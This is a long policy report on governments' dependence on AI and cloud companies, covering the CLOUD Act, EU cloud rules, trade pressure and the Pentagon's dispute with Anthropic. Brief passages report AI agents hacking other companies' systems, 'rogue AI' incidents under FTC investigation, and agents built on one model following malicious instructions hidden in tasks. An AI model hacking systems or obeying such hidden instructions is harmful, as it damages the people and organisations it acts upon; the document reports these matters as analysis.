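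The government already has financial interests of this kind. Common Wealth notes that the government owns 10% of the chip maker Intel and has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China in return for 25% of the proceeds. An official who wanted to stop those sales on security grounds would have to argue for giving up that money.

Until 2010, a single American agency collected the government's offshore oil revenue and enforced safety on the rigs. After the Gulf of Mexico spill, a presidential commission concluded that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety, and the government split the agency up. This is a strong reason not to let AI regulators manage any public shares in AI companies, though a president who wants the shares to rise can still put pressure on both the regulators and those who manage the shares.

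### An economy that relies on AI investment

Lindblom's argument applies especially strongly to the AI industry because so much recent growth has come from it. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The figure overstates how much the country relied on AI, because it includes ordinary business computing and much of the equipment was imported. If $70 of the price of a $100 server goes to foreign suppliers, the purchase adds only $30 to American output. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have helped other industries to grow.

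A narrow rule wouldn't threaten growth on that scale. If companies invest $600 billion a year in AI and a safety rule reduces this by 5%, the loss is $30 billion, about 0.1% of an economy of roughly $31 trillion. Officials are likely to worry more about a panic, in which share prices collapse because a strict rule convinces investors that AI profits will never arrive.

Britain is exposed to such a panic too, although the largest AI companies are American. The large cloud companies have begun borrowing heavily to pay for data centres. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England warned that if AI share prices fell sharply, losses on lending to the industry could add to the damage.

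Governments that rely on the AI boom can draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Some officials will avoid anything that might frighten investors. However, an AI disaster would frighten investors far more than a testing requirement would, which gives these governments a reason to regulate for safety. But the requirement would hurt immediately, while the disaster might happen under a later government or not at all.

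### Infrastructural capture or an uneasy partnership

Späth and Molinero Junior, of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, think that governments' dependence on technology companies and the companies' political influence reinforce each other. An agency outsources a task to a company that does it better, then loses the ability to do the task itself. The agency's dependence gives the company political influence, which the company uses to win more work. They call this the "privatization-dependency loop" and fear that it could slowly lead to state capture, in which private companies control public decisions. They argue that oil companies once influenced the American government from outside, whereas technology companies now run the systems it uses to store records, analyse information and carry out policy.

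AI may deepen governments' dependence on suppliers because officials adopt a model's way of sorting and summarising the world. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to rank applications by risk of fraud. After five years, its staff think in the model's categories, and few remember how to judge a case without them. Changing supplier would then mean retraining staff and rechecking thousands of decisions, as well as moving data.

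There is good evidence that governments are becoming more dependent on their technology suppliers. Späth and Molinero Junior cite a forecast that US federal spending on cloud computing will rise from about $17 billion in 2024 to $30–33 billion in 2028. The evidence that this dependence then gives suppliers political influence is weaker. Späth and Molinero Junior note that SpaceX's revenue from Pentagon contracts grew from about $200 million in 2022 to a projected $3 billion in 2025, as Musk became more powerful in politics. But SpaceX had also cut the cost of reaching orbit to one-eleventh of the Space Shuttle's, and in 2024 it launched 83% of the world's spacecraft, so the Pentagon would have had good reason to hire it even without Musk's campaign donations.

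Governments can also reverse the loop by becoming less dependent on their suppliers. The Pentagon will own and control Starshield, a military satellite network it is paying SpaceX to build. Federal IT managers expected the share of agencies relying on a single cloud to fall from 60% to 35% within three years. Späth and Molinero Junior dismiss the move away from single clouds because it only spreads the risk among several companies. But in the enforcement model, spreading the risk is valuable because it reduces the damage any one supplier can do.

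Common Wealth describes the relationship differently, as one between "frenemies" who need each other and keep testing each other's strength. Washington protects the companies from foreign taxes and regulation, and they help it project power abroad. Each side also wins concessions from the other. The government took a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales, for example, and it controls the permits and energy infrastructure that data centres need. On this view, the state is a partner with its own interests, and its leniency towards the companies may be part of a bargain.

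The two accounts disagree less than the word "frenemies" suggests, since Common Wealth also thinks that power is shifting towards the companies and that Washington could become too dependent to resist them. Its theory is hard to test because it counts a government's loss to a company as evidence of the company's power, but treats a government's win as a penalty the company accepts to keep the partnership going. A better test is whether governments have imposed rules or penalties that their suppliers fought hard to avoid.

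### Governments that acted anyway

A government can take legal action against a supplier's main business while remaining its customer. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, during Trump's first term. It won in August 2024, under Biden, when a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The second Trump administration asked the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In April 2025 another judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising, and the department asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange. Google fought both cases, and federal agencies used its cloud and office software throughout.

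But the government was never likely to lose those services. Google's parent company earns about half its revenue in the United States and wasn't going to leave over a lawsuit, so *q* was close to zero. The cases also concerned search and advertising, which the government doesn't need in the way it needs a cloud provider. They show that dependent governments can act, but they are weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a supplier it couldn't do without.

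Prosecutors were more careful when the Google search case touched on AI. They first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. In March 2025, after hearing from Anthropic, in which Google had invested billions, they dropped the demand, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences for AI. The government may have been protecting a favoured industry. The decision may also have been good competition policy, since Anthropic losing an investor could have strengthened OpenAI.

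In September 2025, the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell Chrome, but he ordered it to share some data with competitors and banned exclusive deals for its search engine. Common Wealth calls these remedies relatively lenient and lists them among the signs of government support for the companies, along with the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) defeat in its case against Meta. But judges made both decisions against the government's wishes, and the FTC under Trump had taken the Meta case to trial. These rulings are poor evidence that dependence made the regulator more lenient, though they show that a willing regulator can fail for other reasons.

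The FTC did better against Amazon, which agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle claims that it tricked people into subscribing to Prime. Amazon takes in $2.5 billion in revenue in about a day and a half. A settlement of that size is weak evidence about structural power either way, because Amazon had no reason to risk its government business over it.

In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make senior executives testify, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI's new federal discount had been due to start two weeks earlier. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

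The subpoenas are the best of these examples, because the government uses these companies' models. But they are only a first step, and a request for documents gives neither company much reason to abandon the government as a customer. A penalty or an order to withdraw a model would be a harder test. Public attention probably helped bring about the new investigation, as Culpepper's theory predicts. In mid-2025, Trump's AI Action Plan had called for a review of the FTC investigations begun under Biden, in case they held back AI innovation. The new investigation came after months of news about AI agents hacking into other companies' systems.

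A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, accusing the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The states don't run foreign policy or compete with China, so they had fewer reasons to hold back. But OpenAI's new government discount also covers state and local governments, including the offices of the attorneys general who are suing.

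## Governments that rely on foreign platforms

An American attorney general who depends on OpenAI is at least relying on a company that American courts can reach. A European ministry that runs on Microsoft's cloud depends on a company that must obey the American government. Microsoft has little reason of its own to abandon the ministry, because it would lose revenue. But an American president could order it to withdraw without bearing that loss, so the chance of withdrawal in the enforcement model depends partly on American foreign policy. For this reason, many governments want more digital sovereignty, which is a state's ability to run essential digital services and enforce its laws without the consent of a foreign supplier or government.

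### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for money and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because large services are cheaper and people want to use what everyone else uses. Businesses build the hubs for profit, but a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

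One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the EU.

The US has since used cloud computing as a chokepoint too. In *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the large American cloud companies stopped taking new Russian customers in 2022, and the US Treasury made them drop the existing ones in June 2024. Russia had two years' warning but could not build a replacement in time. It needed 30,000 new data centre racks a year and was on course to add 4,600 in 2025. Companies patched together whatever software they could find, and in July 2025 hackers exploited weaknesses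 in such a system at the airline Aeroflot, which had to cancel dozens of flights.

European governments supported the sanctions on Russia, but their own public services rely on the same companies. One European minister told Duffy that they had always known this was a risk, but "never thought the United States would be a threat". Using a chokepoint also gives every other customer a reason to look for a way around it.

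### How the CLOUD Act reaches data abroad

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant had no force outside the United States. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled it in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps them. Storing a German ministry's data in Frankfurt therefore does not protect them from American warrants if the provider's American parent can retrieve them.

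Under the Act, investigators still need a warrant or another legal order. A provider can ask a judge to cancel an order that would make it break foreign law, but the Act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, which Britain and Australia have but the EU does not. Intelligence agencies have used a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants.

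In June 2025 French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he couldn't, but that it had never happened. A customer can reduce the risk by encrypting its data and keeping the keys, so that the provider has only scrambled text to hand over. This works better for storage than for AI, because a model normally needs the unencrypted text of a document to summarise it.

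### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Khan had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

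Microsoft doesn't dispute that Khan lost his account. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, denied it had ended or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Smith's denial can be true even though Khan lost his account, because the rest of the court kept its services. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policies.

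Who decided to disconnect Khan is less clear. Microsoft told a committee of the British Parliament that the decision was the court's, "not Microsoft's". According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked the committee to correct the record. Microsoft then repeated that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended services to it, which does not settle who made the decision. But even if the court disconnected Khan, it did so because an American order had made him a legal risk to its supplier.

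The case matters for regulators because sanctioning one official costs almost nothing, whereas cutting off a whole European government would cost American companies billions and frighten their other customers. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the US sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. That December the US barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. A visa ban doesn't affect anyone's email, but an official preparing to fine an American AI company could reasonably wonder whether the next measure would.

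Microsoft has also cut off a government customer on its own initiative. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the newspaper's report that the unit appeared to have moved its data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Having another supplier spared the unit most of the consequences. Being able to switch can help protect governments from foreign pressure, but here it also limited Microsoft's ability to stop the surveillance.

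### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to make European public services less exposed to foreign governments. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The bill would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" and specify which level public bodies need, but it wouldn't ban the three companies. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for the levels.

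| Level | Main conditions for the provider | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has a legal base in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and customers' data there | The provider itself, then a national authority |
| 2 | If foreigners control it, it has measures that prevent their governments from reading the data or interrupting the service | An independent auditor, then a national authority |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country concerned; all staff are EU citizens | As for level 2 |
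| 4 | No foreign control, with no exceptions, and no foreign control of the software either | As for level 2 |

Even level 1 would probably exclude many Chinese companies. A foreign-controlled provider has to guarantee that its home country doesn't make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, and a 2021 Chinese rule requires such reports within 48 hours.

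The system would work in four steps:

1. **Recognition.** A cloud company applies to the authority of the EU country where it has its main office. Other countries then have 60 days to object, and the Commission can settle disputes.
2. **Risk assessment.** Within a year of the law taking effect, and every two years after that, each member state and EU institution identifies which of its activities help to preserve public order. It looks at sectors such as energy and health, and at defence, policing and justice. It decides whether each activity needs level 2, 3 or 4, considering how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign government read them or stopped the service. The Commission can overrule a country's choice.
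3. **Buying.** Public bodies buy services at the level the assessment requires. For all other activities, they have to use services recognised at level 1. These rules cover cloud services that public bodies buy for their exclusive use. Private companies can carry out similar assessments if they wish, though the Commission could later require some of them to do so.
4. **Moving.** If an assessment shows that a service has to move, the public body gets at most 12 months.

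A public body can ignore the required level if no adequate recognised service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. A ministry that has built everything on one company's tools might use the cost exception every time.

The effect of level 2 depends largely on how strictly auditors read it. An American provider would have to show that it prevents its government from accessing data, although the CLOUD Act can compel it to hand over any data it controls. It might manage this by letting a separate European company run the service and hold the encryption keys. The bill defines an independent auditor, which the White House accord did not. An auditor can't sell the provider related services in the year before or after the audit and can't have audited it in the previous ten years, but the provider still picks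 and pays the auditor.

Enforcement is a weaker part of the design because only the country where a provider has its main office could enforce the rules against it. Microsoft runs its European business from Ireland, and Amazon runs its European cloud business from Luxembourg. As a result, two small countries that benefit from these companies' jobs and taxes would probably supervise them for the whole EU.

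The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the bill before it becomes law. Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. Even if the law took effect in early 2027, a ministry might not have to move anything until early 2029.

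### Too expensive, or too weak?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, called the bill discriminatory on the day it came out (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). In October a technology lobby group said that leaving American clouds could cost Europe billions and that the Commission's figures were far off (Hale, 2026, *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions*). The companies that would lose the business have an obvious reason to give a high estimate, but moving would certainly cost something. The Commission's impact assessment needed three reviews by its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, and the last review was positive (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2026, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development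 Act*).

Suppose a ministry pays an American company €10 million a year. A European cloud costs 20% more, and moving costs €4 million once. Over five years, the ministry pays an extra:

5 × €2 million + €4 million = €14 million

For a ministry that would suffer €100 million of damage if it suddenly lost its cloud, the move is worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off over those five years is above 14%. The risk to an ordinary ministry seems lower than that. But if the system pays pensions and a cut-off would do €1 billion of damage, a chance above 1.4% is enough. This supports the Commission's idea of reserving the higher levels for critical services.

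The European think tank Open Future makes the opposite complaint. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), it argues that the bill would probably preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 without going through the full risk assessment. Level 2 would allow "sovereign clouds" that involve American hyperscalers. At level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country after the law has passed. The United States should not qualify under the current wording, because an approved country can't have measures that force a provider to interrupt its service or to enforce sanctions that EU law doesn't recognise. But Open Future worries that the Commission, which would make the decision, is exposed to geopolitical pressure. The think tank wants an independent board of national authorities to coordinate the system, and wants public bodies to use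 several suppliers by default.

The two objections can't both be right about the same purchase. A ministry that stays with Microsoft at level 2 avoids most of the cost of moving but remains dependent on Microsoft. The more activities governments place at levels 3 and 4, the more the bill will cost and the more it will reduce dependence, but governments won't make those choices until after the law has passed. The supply of European alternatives will also limit their choices. European cloud companies are growing but remain a fraction of the size of the American ones, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026).

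European industry has its own interest in strict rules. Connect Europe, an association of telecoms companies that sell or want to sell cloud services, welcomed the bill and asked for measures that create "real market opportunities for European providers" (Connect Europe, 2026). This is another example of Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists. A European cloud monopoly would protect a ministry from American sanctions, but the ministry could still become dependent on it.

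The assurance levels also leave out hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia's chips. If the US stopped exporting them, Europe could not easily add more.

### The Digital Markets Act and American trade pressure

The EU already has a law that could make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 places duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere, for example, and a company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In early June 2026, no cloud service had been designated under the law. The Commission had opened three investigations in November 2025, two into whether to designate particular cloud providers and one into whether the law suits cloud computing. *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers* (Euronews,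 2026) reports that on 25 June the Commission decided Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should face strict rules, a decision that risked angering Washington. The duties become binding six months after a formal designation.

The European Commission's staff use Microsoft's office software, and in March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that this use broke the law. The finding is better evidence of independence than a case about search or advertising, because it concerns services that European governments can't easily do without. The Commission kept the software but changed its contract and settings, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025. In the explanatory text of its cloud bill, the Commission admits that such enforcement has produced "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes".

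American pressure has come mostly through trade. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. In August he also threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he disliked, which would use their dependence on AI hardware to oppose regulation. In November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to looser digital rules.

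The EU has still fined American companies. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, each roughly 0.15% of the company's annual revenue. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion, about 1%, for abusing its power in online advertising. Reuters reported that the Commission had planned to announce Google's fine four days earlier but delayed it after the EU's trade commissioner objected, while the Commission was waiting for the US to cut tariffs on European cars. In December the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under another law.

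American pressure affected the timing of at least one decision but didn't prevent it. It may also have reduced the fines against Apple and Meta, though the Commission had other reasons to keep them modest, such as how recent the violations were. The Digital Omnibus, which delayed parts of the AI Act, also followed tariff threats, but European companies had asked for a delay too. There is no public case of the Commission dropping a decision for fear of losing a cloud service, though such restraint rarely leaves a record. The available evidence suggests that dependence on American trade has softened enforcement a little, while the effect of dependence on American platforms is harder to detect.

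### Countries with less to bargain with

Canada gave way much faster. It had passed a 3% tax on the Canadian revenue of large digital companies, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would cancel it. The US buys about three-quarters of Canada's exports of goods and only about a fifth of the EU's, so Canada had far more to lose. The concession restarted the talks, but on 1 August Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods. Canada may have cared less about the tax than it would about a safety rule. Still, a government that abandons a law within two days of such pressure would have trouble convincing an AI company that it will enforce other laws.

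African governments have even less to bargain with, since the continent has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity. In July 2025 the African Union's legislative body called for a "sovereign digital and AI future". Duffy describes the call as part of an effort to find a position between American and Chinese infrastructure. She expects most countries to combine foreign and local services, because full independence costs too much.

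### Whether Chinese open-weight models help

Chinese open-weight models may offer governments an inexpensive way to reduce their dependence on American companies, but how much they help depends on who runs them. If a health ministry sends patients' records to a Chinese company's online service, it puts them within reach of the Chinese government instead of the American one, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. If the ministry runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, Farrell and Newman's panopticon and chokepoint effects largely disappear for that version of the model.

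But the ministry still needs the developer to keep releasing new versions. If the Chinese government told developers to stop, the ministry's model would still work but fall further behind every month. That is a much milder threat than losing a cloud service overnight, and the ministry would have time to switch.

A downloaded model can also reflect its developer's choices. Chinese models tend to repeat their government's position on subjects such as Taiwan. In September 2025 an American government institute found that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so other testers should check the result. Users can retrain an open-weight model, but only to remove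 behaviour they have noticed.

The ministry would still need chips, probably Nvidia's. Buying Chinese ones is risky because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips, even outside the United States, could violate American export controls. Even with a Chinese model, the ministry would therefore depend on American permission for its hardware.

China has gone furthest in trying to escape that dependence. According to Duffy, it had spent more than $150 billion on making its own semiconductors by 2024, with incomplete results. It relies less on American cloud companies than any European government does, so it has more freedom to regulate AI. But its citizens have no free elections or independent courts to ensure that it uses this freedom for their benefit.

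## When a government punishes an AI supplier

Americans have free elections and independent courts, and a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how well these restrain a government. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic insisted on two limits, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military supplier.

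### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking, for example, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

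In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read, but a model could turn them into a profile of each person. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

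Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", treating Claude as a danger to the military. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

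Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that made army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. The law firm Venable noted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* that governments generally apply the "supply chain risk" label to foreign adversaries.

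The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the orders in the California case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

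Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government's lawyers dropped that argument because Anthropic lacked the access to do so. They argued instead that the government did not trust Anthropic, which the memo tied partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

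A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The parallel designation was still in force, so he was not defying the court, though it sounded that way.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't change a deployed model, but it shapes each new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson argued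 in dissent that Congress had meant deceptive acts of sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Both courts left it free to do so |
| Claude excluded from military systems, including contractors' work on them | Lin set it aside under one law; the D.C. Circuit upheld it under the other |
| Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
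| Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled that no law allowed it |
| Anthropic forced to supply Claude without limits | Hegseth threatened it but never did it |

The judges also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he asked Anthropic to accept a clause, not to keep quiet. But the refusal can explain only why the Pentagon would want Claude out of military systems, not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using it or why a bootmaker should stop too. Lin's explanation, that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, fits those wider orders better.

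On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words supported the opposite reading. The case was still open in mid-November.

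### Who decides how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected leaders, not vendors, should decide how to defend the country, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical technology may keep control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, but an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer.

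Anthropic's case rests on the principle that a company may refuse uses it thinks are wrong, and say so, without being punished. A limit to "lawful" uses is also weaker than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers initially decide which uses are lawful, and some operations are too secret for anyone to challenge in court.

Officials also need developers to speak openly about what their models can't do safely. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Michael is now designing a system for reporting AI incidents. A company deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure to it will remember how his memo treated its competitor's public statements.

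These principles are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere. It can drop Anthropic and keep full command of the military, while Anthropic keeps its limits and loses the contract. The principles conflict when the military needs something that only one supplier has, because that supplier's refusal then works like a veto. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so his complaint about a veto was weak.

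### What each side stood to lose

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, but only over several months. Hegseth called the company a security risk and, in the same post, required it to keep supplying the military for up to six months. In June, Michael said the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds done, according to MeriTalk, with OpenAI's and Google's models replacing Claude on classified networks. At that pace, the move would take five or six months. Michael had an interest in making it sound easy, but the BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

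The Pentagon's action against Anthropic is better evidence than the Google lawsuits that a government can act against a supplier it relies on, because Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. Competition among suppliers limited the damage from leaving enough for the Pentagon to act. But the Pentagon was fighting a company's safety limits, not enforcing a safety rule, so the case gives little indication of whether it would act as boldly to protect the public.

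The government also remained interested in Anthropic's best technology. In April, while the military label was still in effect, news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Amodei signed the accord on AI safety at the White House on 29 September, the date MeriTalk gives as the deadline for the military and its contractors to remove Anthropic's software.

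Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year. The company told Lin that the full set of orders could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least twenty times as much. The government's power over Anthropic therefore came mainly from its authority over other companies rather than from its own purchases. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the orders, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with a federal agency. The injunction came 27 days after the orders, so nobody knows how many others would have left.

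Competition also weakened Anthropic's limits, as it had when Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### The NSA's request

Governments can also pressure companies without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes improved attacks on a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

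The AI companies' later discoveries worried officials more. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they replied in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks.

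The NSA had a good reason to ask, because if a company published a way to break banks' encryption before the banks could replace it, criminals could use the method. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it may want some weaknesses to stay secret for its own use. Outsiders can't tell which aim is behind a private request. A pause would also delay the discovery of flaws that foreign researchers might find anyway.

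There is no public evidence that the NSA threatened anyone. But the same government had tried to bar Anthropic from all federal work nine months earlier, so both companies had reason to wonder how it would respond to a refusal. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case Lin relied on, in which the NRA said that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. The court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing someone's speech. That distinction is hard to enforce when a request is private and the company has its own reasons to agree. The joint statement suggests that these two companies felt able to refuse at least part of what the NSA wanted, though both are unusually rich and hard to replace.

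### Whether courts and elections make a strong state trustworthy

A government that can drop an AI supplier within months has a power that a regulator dependent on that supplier lacks. That power alone doesn't make the government trustworthy, because officials can use it to settle a grudge as well as to enforce a safety rule. Defenders of public regulation reply that elections and courts do much more to correct a state's mistakes than markets do to correct a company's.

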